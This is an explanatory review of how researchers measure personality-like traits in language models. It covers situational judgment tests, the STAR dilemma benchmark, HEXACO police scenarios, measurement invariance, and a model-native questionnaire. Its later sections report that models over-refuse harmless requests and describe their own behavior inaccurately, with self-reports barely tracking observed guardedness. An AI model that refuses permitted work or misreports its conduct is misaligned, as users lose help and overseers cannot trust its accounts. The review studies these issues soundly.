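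For 46% of the items, including the situation made no significant difference. The share rises to 71% with a stricter threshold that corrects for the number of comparisons. In a second experiment, with 552 pilots and items on flying, teamwork and integrity, the corresponding shares were 43% and 63%. In a third, 40 people explained their choices aloud as they answered the teamwork items without the situations. They often compared the options with one another or considered what is generally good for a team.

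The answer options can reveal a lot about the situation. One option in the integrity test is "Take home the scarf and keep your mouth shut", and most readers could guess from it that somebody is stealing. The situation mattered more when the options referred to specific circumstances, such as how to involve a team in preparing urgent training material.

The 71% figure is a generous estimate of the items that don't need their situations, because a strict threshold makes it harder to detect a difference and because people may get an item right with and without the situation for different reasons. *Clearly Defined Constructs and Specific Situations Are the Currency of SJTs* (2016), a commentary on Lievens and Motowidlo's article, disputes both that measuring domain knowledge is the only way forward and that test designers should give situations less importance. *Putting judging situations into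 situational judgment tests* (2015) proposes adding questions on how people interpret the situation, because existing tests concentrate on the responses. Corstjens, Lievens and Krumm (2017), in *Situational Judgement Tests for Selection*, place many tests between the two views.

The practical lesson for anyone who converts a scale into scenarios is to remove the situation and check whether the answers change. If answers to "Should I forgive Dana?" stay the same without the apology and the earlier broken promise, those details make the scenario more realistic but add little to the measurement.

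### "What would you do?" and "What should one do?"

Test developers can ask people taking a situational judgment test (SJT) either what they would do or what the most effective response would be. Psychologists call the first a behavioral tendency instruction and the second a knowledge instruction. According to Krumm and colleagues, McDaniel's 2007 meta-analysis showed that a knowledge instruction makes an SJT more like an ordinary knowledge test. With that instruction, the SJT measures maximal performance, the best people can do, whereas asking what they would do comes closer to measuring typical performance.

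In practice, the choice of instruction can make little difference. Krumm and colleagues varied the instruction in their first experiment and found no significant effect on scores. *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity* describes a study that randomly gave 2,184 medical college applicants one instruction or the other, with the same test content. Contrary to earlier research in low-stakes settings, the study found no important difference. This makes sense because an applicant who wants a place has good reason to say she would do whatever she thinks she should do.

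A request for advice resembles the knowledge instruction because it asks what someone should do, not what the adviser would do. ValueBench's questions and STAR's scenarios both make the target model the adviser.

A converted personality scale gives higher scores to answers that express more of the trait, whereas a knowledge test gives the highest score to the most effective answer, whatever trait it expresses. Suppose an adviser recommends forgiveness only where it is wise. The adviser will look forgiving if forgiveness is wise in fifteen of twenty scenarios, and unforgiving if it is wise in only five. The score then depends mainly on which scenarios the researcher wrote. To interpret it as a disposition, we'd need scenarios in which several answers are equally sensible but differ in how forgiving they are.

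### From people to models

Testing on people can reveal a bad conversion early and cheaply. A researcher can give the same people the original scale and the new scenarios, then check whether both measures rank them in a similar order. If the measures barely agree, as with compliance, the researcher can't rely on the original scale's validation and needs separate evidence for the scenarios. To find out which change affected the scores, the researcher can also randomly assign people to versions with or without the situation, or to versions worded with "would" or "should". For a test like ValueBench or STAR, the human version would have to use the same requests for advice, because results from multiple-choice items about what people themselves would do apply only loosely.

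Good results from people wouldn't validate the scenarios for models. Lievens and Motowidlo argue that the scores correlate with traits partly because agreeable people come to believe that agreeable behavior works. A language model can learn the same thing from its training text, which often describes the consequences of kindness and rudeness, but it won't necessarily behave agreeably when carrying out a task. The correlation of 0.68 for self-consciousness was measured in people who took two tests, so we can't assume a similar link in a model.

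Correlations also don't validate the level of the scores, which is all a single model provides. A model that picks the calm option in all eight self-consciousness items scores zero. A person who scores zero has probably stayed calm in front of an audience, but the model's score may only show that it can identify the option describing a calm speaker.

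## STAR: empathy and impulsiveness scales turned into dilemmas for assistants

In STAR, a language model advises someone with a dilemma. Taubenfeld and colleagues based the dilemmas on scales of empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, four of the 15 traits in a framework called trait emotional intelligence. They also had hundreds of people judge the same dilemmas, so they can compare each model's advice with human opinion, which ValueBench doesn't allow.

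### From 332 statements to 2,262 dilemmas

The researchers collected 332 statements from twelve published questionnaires. Removing duplicates and fillers (neutral items that disguise what a questionnaire measures) left 260. They then had Google's Gemini 3 Pro reword each statement as a recommendation beginning "I recommend that a person should" and reject those that made no sense in this form. They reviewed all 260 results by hand and kept 155.

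Gemini 3 wrote 16 short messages from each of the 155 statements, 2,480 in total. In each message, a user asks for advice and offers two courses of action, one in line with the statement and one against it. The prompt either specified which action people should prefer or asked for a dilemma with no clear answer, so that the set would contain both easy and hard cases.

Three annotators read each message next to its reworded statement. They identified which action supported the statement, or rejected the message if it offered no real choice or didn't have one action supporting the statement and one opposing it. The researchers kept the 2,262 messages that passed with all three, about 91%. Ten more annotators per message, from a pool of 550, then chose the action they thought was better, producing about 23,000 annotations across the 2,262 scenarios. An earlier version of the paper had 161 statements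 and 2,357 scenarios.

The three annotators could detect mismatches. When the researchers deliberately paired 100 messages with the wrong statements, the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%, and the remaining 13 messages happened to fit their new statements. So the two actions do represent agreement and disagreement with the reworded statement. But the annotators' instructions didn't include the original item, so they couldn't notice what the rewording had changed.

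### One item on empathy

STAR turns the original item "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" into a recommendation to other people, that anyone who is upset at someone "should try to put themselves in their shoes". Taubenfeld and colleagues give two reasons for the change. First, an assistant can respond to a user's anger without having any of its own. Second, the original wording is ambiguous for an adviser. If a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam, a model that "puts itself in another's shoes" could take the user's side and recommend sleep, or take the friend's side and recommend helping.

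The new wording settles the matter in favor of the third person, which has an odd result. In an invented example, a user writes, "My sister missed my birthday dinner without calling, and I've written her a furious message. She has been working nights. Should I send it now, or first try to see the evening from her side?" One model replies, "See it from her side first. You can send the message tomorrow." Another replies, "That must have hurt, and you have every right to say so. Send it tonight."

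STAR scores the first reply as empathetic and the second as unempathetic, although the second shows more feeling for the user. The empathy score therefore measures how often a model recommends that users consider someone else, rather than the model's own sensitivity to the user, which is what most people would mean by empathy in an assistant.

The first reply could also come from caution. A model that tells everyone to wait a day before sending an angry message would give the same advice and look both empathetic and unimpulsive.

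### The statements that dropped out

The filter removed 105 of the 260 statements, or 40%. To stay in, a statement had to describe something a person could be advised to do or aim for, such as seeking help or taking responsibility for one's jealousy. The researchers excluded bodily reactions ("I sweat when anxious"), abilities ("I can tell if people are lying") and things that happen to a person, such as being taken advantage of.

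These exclusions are sensible, since advice to sweat less, for example, wouldn't be useful. But they all remove things a person can't choose, leaving only deliberate conduct, about which people have opinions. The empathy measure no longer covers skill at reading other people, so a model could get a perfect score without ever noticing that somebody is upset. The assertiveness measure no longer covers the experience of being exploited, which is often how people discover that they lack assertiveness.

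Turning the scale into dilemmas changes what is measured more for impulsiveness than for empathy. An impulsive person acts before thinking, and many questionnaire items measure this tendency. But a model may reason at length before recommending immediate action, so impulsive advice doesn't show that the model reached it impulsively.

Taubenfeld and colleagues don't report how many statements each trait lost, but a rough estimate is possible. The published lengths of the twelve questionnaires add up to 332 items. Each retained statement produced 16 scenarios, and nearly every scenario received ten annotations, so a trait's share of the annotations should be close to its share of the 155 retained statements.

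| Trait | Items in the source questionnaires | Share of annotations | Statements kept (estimate) | Proportion kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 135 | 34% | 52 | 39% |
| Emotion regulation | 66 | 17% | 26 | 40% |
| Assertiveness | 70 | 22% | 34 | 49% |
| Impulsiveness | 61 | 27% | 42 | 69% |

The annotation counts come from the earlier version of the paper. The losses include duplicates and filler items as well as statements the filter removed. Part of the loss for empathy is harmless, because one of its four questionnaires contains 20 filler items and some of the others share items. Emotion regulation probably lost the most statements to the filter. Impulsiveness kept most of its statements, but the rewording changed them a great deal.

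Even the remaining statements don't all measure the same thing. The ones on emotion regulation come from questionnaires that cover rethinking a stressful situation, hiding one's feelings, and talking to others about them. In one of the published scenarios, a manager who is terrified of layoffs asks whether to admit this to an equally frightened team. Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it, while 90% of the annotators preferred to hide it. A model that always recommends openness would score low on statements about limiting emotional expression and high on statements about seeking support, so its average for the trait would look moderate.

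### Two sentences and no hedging

Along with the user's message, STAR gives the target model an instruction to reply in at most two sentences and to recommend exactly one of the two actions, never both or neither.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found in early trials that this request was necessary. Without it, models often gave long lists of considerations, and most models frequently replied that either action could be right. The researchers argue that a model often has an inclination even when it hedges, and that any user who wants a straight answer could reveal that inclination with the same simple request.

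This is a reasonable defense of the prompt, but it means the scores measure only what a model recommends when someone insists on a choice. Users who don't insist will often get a discussion of both sides, and that hedging is also part of the model's behavior. Two models with the same STAR score could differ greatly in how often they make a recommendation without being pressed.

The instruction also rules out good advice. In another published scenario, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their work schedule or savings. Grok 4 recommended booking now because the user could adjust their schedule or finances later. All ten annotators preferred to wait. A careful friend might have suggested checking the cancellation terms and their bank balance first, which takes about three minutes. STAR's prompt forbids this answer, and if a model gave it anyway,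 the judge would have to classify it as neither action.

### The question for the annotators

The ten annotators who supplied the human reference answered a different question from the one in the original questionnaires. They were told to select the action they thought was "overall preferable" and offered the best path forward. They did not have to say what they would do themselves, as with the knowledge instruction in SJTs for people.

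The question suits a comparison with an assistant's advice, because both the annotators and the model say what somebody else should do. But the result describes the annotators' opinions about good conduct, though Taubenfeld and colleagues present it as evidence about human dispositions. To learn how impulsive the annotators are, the researchers would have needed to ask them about their own behavior.

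No annotator is reported to have completed the original scales. On Google's research blog, Taubenfeld and colleagues note that peer-reviewed work supports the validity and reliability of the questionnaires they used, but that work concerns people rating themselves on the complete questionnaires. Nobody has shown that people who score high on an impulsiveness scale prefer the impulsive actions in STAR, and we can't assume they do, because SJTs correlate unevenly with questionnaires in people.

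The missing evidence would have taken little extra work to collect. The 550 annotators made about 42 judgments each, on average, and one of the impulsiveness scales in STAR has only eight items. If the annotators had also completed that scale, the researchers could have checked whether a person's score on it correlates with their choices.

Unlike the models, the annotators could also answer "about the same". They did so in 7% of cases, and the researchers counted each such answer as half a vote for each action.

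### What the judge decides

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, is given the user's message, the target model's reply and short descriptions of the two actions. It classifies the reply as recommending the first action, the second or neither, and gives a brief explanation. Despite the instruction to commit to an action, 4% of replies contained no choice that the judge could identify, and the researchers excluded them. They collected 20 replies per scenario from each model, so 99% of scenarios still had at least ten usable replies.

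This task is much narrower than the one in ValueBench, where the judge had to place a reply on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers reviewed 100 randomly chosen verdicts and found all of them correct. If the judge made errors at a rate $e$, the chance of 100 correct verdicts would be $(1-e)^{100}$. This falls to 5% when $e$ is about 0.03, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%.

That is still very good, but 100 verdicts across 25 models is only about four per model, so the check could easily miss a problem the judge has with one model's style. The replies were also short and had to take a side, which makes them easy to classify. The judge may not do as well on the long, balanced answers that models give without these constraints.

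The judge is not given the name of the trait or the statement behind the scenario, so its accuracy doesn't show whether an action expresses the trait. The judge correctly reports that Grok 4 recommended booking the trip, but whether this recommendation is impulsive depends on other things, such as how easy the booking is to cancel. Grok's recommendation relied on the user being able to sort out the details later. If the fare were fully refundable, booking first and checking afterwards would be prudent. Researchers can correct for a known rate of judge error, but this would not fix a wrong link between action and trait.

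STAR links an action to a reworded questionnaire statement, and that statement to a trait. The three annotators checked that the action agrees with the reworded statement, which gives good support for the first link. For the second, STAR relies on the original questionnaire's scoring key, which was made for the statement before it was reworded.

### How far the models agree with people

STAR's basic quantity is the trait-positive rate (TPR), the percentage of choices in a scenario that go to the action expressing the trait. For people, it comes from the ten annotators, and for a model, from its 20 replies. The distributional gap, which Taubenfeld and colleagues call trait misalignment, is the absolute difference between the two:

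$$\text{gap}(s) = \left|\text{TPR}_{\text{human}}(s) - \text{TPR}_{\text{model}}(s)\right|$$

Suppose six of ten annotators choose the empathetic action in an empathy scenario, three choose the other action, and one answers "about the same". The human TPR is 65%. If a model recommends the empathetic action in 19 of 20 replies, its TPR is 95% and the gap is 30 percentage points.

Directional alignment asks only whether people and the model lean the same way:

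$$\text{DA}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (\text{TPR}_{\text{human}}(s) - 0.5)(\text{TPR}_{\text{model}}(s) - 0.5) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here both rates are above one half, so the value is 1. The researchers average the value over the scenarios where at least 80% of annotators agreed, which would exclude this scenario.

The gap and the directional alignment would stay the same if we swapped the labels and called the other action empathetic, because every TPR would become 100% minus its old value. The paper doesn't discuss this, but it means the results on agreement with people don't depend on whether STAR measures empathy or impulsiveness. Only claims about a particular trait, such as the claim that models lean towards impulsiveness, require the actions to reflect that trait.

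The 25 models include small open models as well as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Newer models have since replaced those four. When all ten annotators agreed, the large models almost always recommended the action the annotators chose. When agreement was between 80% and 90%, even the best large models went against the majority in 15% to 20% of scenarios. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) did much worse, often barely better than chance.

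Some of the large models' disagreement with people may come from the small number of annotators. If the wider population were evenly split over a scenario, ten randomly chosen people would still split at least eight to two about 11% of the time. A few of the scenarios that STAR classes as consensus are therefore probably ones that divide people, and no model could do better than chance on those. The small number of annotators can't explain the small models' poor results, because those models also disagreed with people when agreement among annotators was very high.

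Many models recommended the same action almost every time, even in scenarios where people were divided. When the human TPR was near 50%, the gap for these models was therefore close to 50 points, the largest possible value. Sampling error is a minor concern here. With only ten annotators and 20 replies, a model that matched the wider population perfectly would show an average gap of about 15 points in an evenly split scenario, far below the observed gaps.

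Taubenfeld and colleagues call this overconfidence, but they measured how consistently a model repeats a choice, not whether it overestimates how good its advice is. A model with a very slight preference for one action could recommend it 20 times out of 20 when told to recommend exactly one, and so could a person who answered the same question 20 times. The variation among ten annotators is between people, so a closer counterpart would be one reply from each of ten different models. The current version of the paper also includes this comparison.

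Whether a wide gap is a fault depends on how the model is used. A researcher who uses it to simulate survey respondents needs it to reproduce the split. Someone who asks for advice once gets a single recommendation, and would not benefit from an assistant that picked at random to reflect public opinion. She might benefit from hearing that people disagree, but the prompt limits length and bans hedging, which leaves little room for that. Taubenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a model should ideally recognize the merits of the other option, and leave this to future work.

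In divided scenarios (those with less than 70% agreement), the models did not all lean the same way. Even leading models differed considerably in how often they supported a trait, and the researchers suggest that different training methods produce different dispositions. Consistent differences between models on the same scenarios are good evidence that the models give different advice, but they don't establish what the difference should be called.

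The human reference is also culturally narrow, because about 93% of the annotations came from people in the United States and England. Rates of support for each trait were similar across nationalities, ages and genders, but the remaining 7% of annotations are too few and too mixed to show what people elsewhere would prefer. A manager in another country, for example, might have different reasons for hiding or admitting fear.

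### Self-ratings and choices

Each scenario was written from a statement, so the researchers could also compare a model's description of its advice with the advice it gives. They asked each model to rate its agreement with the statements from 1 to 7, then looked at its choices in the corresponding scenarios. They used only the divided scenarios, reasoning that in the others a model may follow an obvious social norm whatever its disposition.

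All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on impulsiveness, yet most chose the impulsive action more than half the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues see this as a gap between stated values and "revealed behavior". In their blog summary, they describe the models as "leaning toward impulsiveness".

The models rated the reworded statements, such as "I recommend that a person should…", rather than the original items. This makes the comparison fairer, since the ratings and the choices both concern advice. But it therefore tests how well models describe their own advice, and provides little evidence about the human questionnaires in their original form.

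The larger difficulty is that a rating of 4 and a choice rate of 50% are midpoints of different things. A rating below 4 means that the model disagrees with recommending impulsive conduct in general, while the choice rate also depends on the scenarios. If Gemini had made the flash sale last for a week, far fewer models would have recommended booking at once, and the rate would have dropped even though the models were the same. Across all the impulsiveness scenarios, the annotators preferred the impulsive action about 42% of the time. That figure reflects the prompt, which asked for a balanced set, and doesn't measure how impulsive people are.

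Using only divided scenarios makes the level even harder to interpret, because in these scenarios the impulsive action is about as attractive as the alternative. Many people who call themselves cautious would probably choose the impulsive action about half the time. People might therefore show the same supposed inconsistency, but we can't tell because no annotator did both tasks.

Scott Dickman's 1990 inventory, one of the source questionnaires, distinguishes functional impulsivity, meaning quick decisions that serve a person well, from the dysfunctional kind. This distinction is another reason for caution, because a model could reject recklessness in its ratings and still recommend quick action where it helps, without contradicting itself.

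Comparing how the models rank avoids the problem of the two midpoints. If self-ratings have any predictive value, models that rate themselves as more impulsive should choose impulsive actions more often, wherever the midpoints lie. Taubenfeld and colleagues report that the ratings frequently fail to predict the order of the models within a trait. This is their better evidence against self-report, but it isn't conclusive, because ratings that all fall below 4 leave little room to separate the models, and unreliable scores would weaken any correlation. Several of the 25 models also come from the same families, so they provide less independent evidence than 25 unrelated models would.

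Within each model, the researchers also checked whether it chose an action more often when it agreed more strongly with the statement behind that action. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative. They advise against treating the negative trends as a stable pattern. That seems right, because each statement has at most 16 scenarios, and fewer once the researchers leave out those with more agreement, so each point in the comparison is noisy.

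The choices are "revealed behavior" in the sense that assistants do give advice, but the user's situation is hypothetical and nothing happens after the reply. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that questionnaire-style prompts about hypothetical scenarios are inadequate tests of AI agents, which could carry out the actions described and so pose greater risks. For example, an agent with access to the user's bank account might recommend the trip to Iceland but still ask for confirmation before paying, and STAR's scores would not help us predict whether it would ask.

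### Tests in which the traits compete

Each STAR scenario sets a trait against its opposite, so a model's score on one trait doesn't limit its scores on the others. A model could favor empathy in every empathy scenario and assertiveness in every assertiveness scenario. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) instead gives language models situational judgment tests (SJTs) in which the traits compete with each other.

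The tests use the HEXACO model of personality, which has six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Psychology experts wrote 20 scenarios from police work, each with six reasonable responses, one for each trait. A language model then produced variations that differed in urgency, threat and ambiguity. The tested models played police officers with invented life histories. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google.

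The experts noticed that some responses expressed several traits at once. Yost and colleagues call this problem trait bleed. They had a judge rate how well each response fitted its trait from 1 to 5, and had a model rewrite every response that scored below 5. STAR has no such step and would benefit from one. In one of its scenarios, a user wants to confront a colleague who is spreading lies about their work. Confronting the colleague at once is both assertive and impulsive, but STAR scores it only for the trait whose statement led to the scenario.

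Removing the overlap creates a problem in the HEXACO tests, because choosing the response for one trait always means rejecting the responses for the other five. For example, an officer who finds cash missing from the evidence room may pick the conscientious response and check the records. He gets no credit for honesty, although he may be entirely honest. The shares of choices that go to the six traits must add up to 1, so a model's share for honesty can fall simply because it became more conscientious.

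This also affects correlations with anything outside the test. For any outside measure $Y$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{6} \operatorname{cov}(p_t, Y) = \operatorname{cov}(1, Y) = 0,$$

so if some traits go up with $Y$, others have to go down. Yost and colleagues report two clusters of traits. Agreeableness, openness, emotionality and honesty-humility went with better results on EmoBench, a test of emotional intelligence, and worse results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Conscientiousness and extraversion showed the opposite pattern. Which traits fall into which cluster is informative, but for scores based on shares of choices, some opposition between traits was bound to appear.

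The researchers also gave the same simulated officers a HEXACO questionnaire. Its scores correlated with the SJT scores at 0.25 to 0.35, which they describe as a range typically accepted as convergent evidence, though it means the two measures share only 6% to 12% of their variance. Low correlations are partly to be expected, because an officer can score high on all six traits in the questionnaire but not in the SJT. For agreeableness, SJT scores predicted EmoBench results better than questionnaire scores did, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.51 respectively.

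The trait scores were very stable when the researchers repeated the test. But the situation accounted for 38.9% of the variance in choices, while the average effect of the simulated officer accounted for only 3.8%. A profile from these tests therefore depends on the mix of police scenarios used, and a different mix could easily make another trait score highest.

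## A questionnaire built for language models, checked by people and by judges

ValueBench, STAR and the HEXACO tests all take their constructs from human psychology. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop testing AI with human tests and develop tests specific to AI. They compare a language model's score on a human test to a reading from a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse to measure.

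Sühr and colleagues give two reasons why a human test may fail on a model. First, psychologists calibrate a test's items on a defined population, such as English-speaking adults, and the items may not work the same way outside it. Second, the construct may not transfer, because psychologists define personality by how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving, and models may differ from one another in other ways.

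They also point out that a model's average score can look human without meaning much. In one reference sample, people's averages on the Big Five ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. If a scale has equal numbers of forward and reversed items, a model that gives the same answer to every item averages 3, so its score looks like an ordinary person's.

### Measurement invariance

To find out whether a test works in the same way for people and models, researchers check for measurement invariance. If $X$ stands for the answers, $\xi$ for the level of the construct and $g$ for the group, the definition that Sühr and colleagues use is

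$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every level $y$ and every group $g$, where $F$ is the distribution of answers. In words, a person and a model that are equally forgiving should be equally likely to give each answer. For a single item, a simple version of the relationship is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the answer depends on the construct, the intercept $\alpha_i$ is the expected answer when $\xi$ is zero, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise.

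*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models used as substitutes for survey respondents, sets out the three steps researchers usually follow to test for invariance. Configural invariance means the same items go together in both groups, metric invariance means the loadings are also equal, and scalar invariance means the intercepts are equal too. Suppose agreement with "I find it easy to forgive people who let me down" rises by 0.6 points per unit of forgiveness in both people and models, but the intercept is half a point higher for models. The item then has metric but not scalar invariance, and a model will score half a point higher on it than an equally forgiving person.

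Sühr and colleagues illustrate a failure with a Big Five questionnaire item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance, and the item did not load above 0.3 on any of the five traits.

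This example is weaker than it looks, because all 100 runs come from one model, whose answers presumably differ mainly by chance. We'd expect a low loading even for a good item, just as we would if we asked one person the same question 100 times. The researchers also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, and report that they also found no invariance when they created variation in other ways, such as with role-playing instructions.

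Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, avoid this problem by comparing 56 different models. They describe the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ the trait, and $k_j$ is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. The term $b_i$ is a response bias, a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the item is about. Before any reverse scoring, a respondent's average is $\theta_i + b_i$ on forward items and $2m - \theta_i + b_i$ on reversed items. The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction, so across respondents

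$$\operatorname{cov}(\bar{x}_{\text{forward}}, \bar{x}_{\text{reversed}}) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

A negative covariance means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive covariance means that they differ mainly in bias. Among 20,993 people who answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, the correlation between the two averages was between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among the models, it was between +0.61 and +0.81. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. The bias was smaller in more capable models but did not disappear.

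*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that, across 50 models and 45 human questionnaires, a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in scores between models. Questionnaires on many constructs therefore partly measured the same thing.

Human tests also often fail strict invariance between groups of people. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites evidence that an index of "emancipative values" lacks invariance across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects strict invariance as a requirement. So a failed test of invariance doesn't show that a construct is meaningless for models. But the models in Meyer and colleagues' study barely differed in the traits at all, which is a more serious problem than a shifted intercept.

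### The case for keeping borrowed constructs

A researcher can also respond to these failures by changing the borrowed construct. Lin recommends keeping its theoretical core, removing wording that only makes sense for people, and tying the prompts to observable outputs. The researcher then names the result cautiously and validates it from scratch. For example, forgiveness might become "recommends repairing a relationship after a wrong", with no claim about how easily the model forgives.

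A construct redefined in this way doesn't have to work identically in models and people unless researchers compare the two. Lin doesn't require measurement invariance in a study of a single model, but comparisons between models, or between versions of one model, may need it. For instance, the same answer to a question about drugs could come from general caution in one model and from a fixed refusal in another.

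Sühr and colleagues don't rule out this approach. They expect some AI constructs to overlap with human ones, but object to transferring a construct without substantial evidence that it is relevant and works the same way. Lin would start by adapting a human construct and then test the adaptation, while Sühr and colleagues would first look for the dimensions along which models differ. Starting from a human construct makes it easier to connect the result to existing theory, but the researcher may never ask about over-refusal or unwanted disclaimers, which matter to users but don't appear in human questionnaires.

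### 300 items about how assistants behave

The disagreement affects how we interpret the evidence on self-report. In STAR, the models' ratings of their own advice often failed to predict their choices, but the statements they rated came from human scales. Perhaps models can describe their behavior quite well, but human questionnaires cover the wrong things.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this possibility with a new questionnaire. It covers 12 tendencies that, according to earlier research, vary between language models, including flattery, hedging and refusing harmless requests. For each tendency, a model rates 20 statements from 1 to 5 (240 in total) and picks the reply it would most likely give in five scenarios (60 in total). The statements describe behavior instead of feelings, as in "I provide more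 context and background than the user explicitly asked for".

Contreras collected the data in March and April 2026. The 25 models came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were recent at the time. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation, and its score on an item is the average over those runs.

Contreras then used factor analysis to find which statements get related answers. Suppose models that agree that they decline doubtful requests also tend to agree that they would rather refuse too much than too little, but neither answer is related to their answers about reply length. Factor analysis would explain this pattern with one dimension, or factor, behind the two statements on refusal and another behind the statements on length. Every statement gets a loading on every factor, a number that shows how strongly the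 two are related. The researcher decides how many factors to keep and names each one based on the statements with high loadings on it.

A standard statistical rule suggested 19 factors here, many of them small and hard to interpret. After comparing solutions with five to nine, Contreras kept five. A statement stayed in the questionnaire if its loading was at least 0.40 on one factor and below 0.30 on all the others, which left 100 of the 240. Contreras named the factors as follows:

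- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with them.
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment.
- Guardedness: caution and refusal of ambiguous requests.
- Boldness: originality, confidence and willingness to give opinions.
- Verbosity: disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help.

To check that the factors were repeatable, Contreras analyzed runs 1 to 15 and runs 16 to 30 separately and compared the loadings. If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the lists of loadings on a factor in the two halves, Tucker's congruence coefficient is

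$$\varphi = \frac{\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

Congruence equals 1 when the loadings have the same pattern, and researchers usually treat 0.95 or more as a match. All five factors reached at least 0.957. But both halves contain the same 25 models, so this mostly shows that the models answer consistently, not that other models would produce the same factors. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, the factors usually changed little, but without OpenAI's four models the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.61. The five factors also fit the data poorly in a stricter test, falling well short of the standard Contreras had set in advance.

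### High alphas without a shared trait

Cronbach's alpha was between 0.93 and 0.97 for all five scales, which would be excellent for a human questionnaire. But a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content can also produce a high alpha.

For example, Contreras also gave the models a standard Big Five questionnaire, and alpha for the full extraversion scale was only 0.17. With the forward items alone, it was 0.93. Models that agreed with one forward item tended to agree with the others, but they did not disagree with the reversed items as extraverts would. A researcher who used only the forward items would have concluded that the scale was highly reliable.

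The five new scales are vulnerable to the same problem. Contreras worded about half of the original statements in reverse, but in the final scoring key all the statements in a scale count in the same direction. Agreeing always raises the scores for guardedness, boldness and verbosity and lowers those for responsiveness and deference. These scales can't separate a trait from a habit of agreeing, and Contreras acknowledges that this habit may inflate the alphas. The habit can't be the whole explanation, because it would tend to produce one factor rather than five.

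The names of the factors are also uncertain. A model's deference score rises when it disagrees that it often uses encouraging language, and its boldness score rises when it agrees that it adds reminders that individual situations differ. Most readers would not see either answer as a sign of the trait. All 25 models scored between 1.01 and 1.98 on deference, and Contreras concludes that they reject a deferential description of themselves. Taken literally, the scores show that the models agreed with most of 26 statements, many of which describe good practice, such as matching an answer's length to the question's complexity.

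### Comparing self-report with behavior

For the behavioral test, Contreras wrote 20 messages of the kind users send, four for each factor. In one, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts. In another, the user asks the difference between a crocodile and an alligator. Each model replied to every message five times, giving 2,500 replies.

Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored the replies from 1 to 5 on five statements, one for each factor, such as whether the assistant "deferred to the user rather than offering its own judgment". No judge scored replies from its own developer's models. A group of 151 people also rated 300 of the replies on the same statements. The wording was sometimes reversed.

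The table shows the correlations across the 25 models. The last column gives the reliability of the human ratings after Contreras averaged them for each model.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
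| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

People and judges agreed moderately about how the models behave, with a mean correlation of 0.51. The models' self-descriptions were almost unrelated to the human ratings, with a mean correlation of 0.09 and a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings limits these correlations, but correcting for it makes little difference for four of the factors, whose correlations stay between −0.18 and 0.26. For verbosity, the corrected correlation is 0.71.

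The results for guardedness are the strongest evidence against self-report. People rated this factor most reliably and agreed with the judges most closely on it, so the models do seem to differ in how guarded they are. But a model's self-report gave no useful indication of how guarded it was. Self-report also matched behavior poorly when no raters were involved, since self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in a model's replies.

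Contreras concludes that human vocabulary can't explain the gap between self-report and behavior, because the gap remains with constructs made for models. That is fair for borrowed constructs, but a mismatch between the questionnaire and the ratings could still explain part of the gap. The raters judged one sentence based on the factor's name, and the names fit some of the scales poorly. Verbosity, which came closest to agreement, is also the scale whose statements best match its name.

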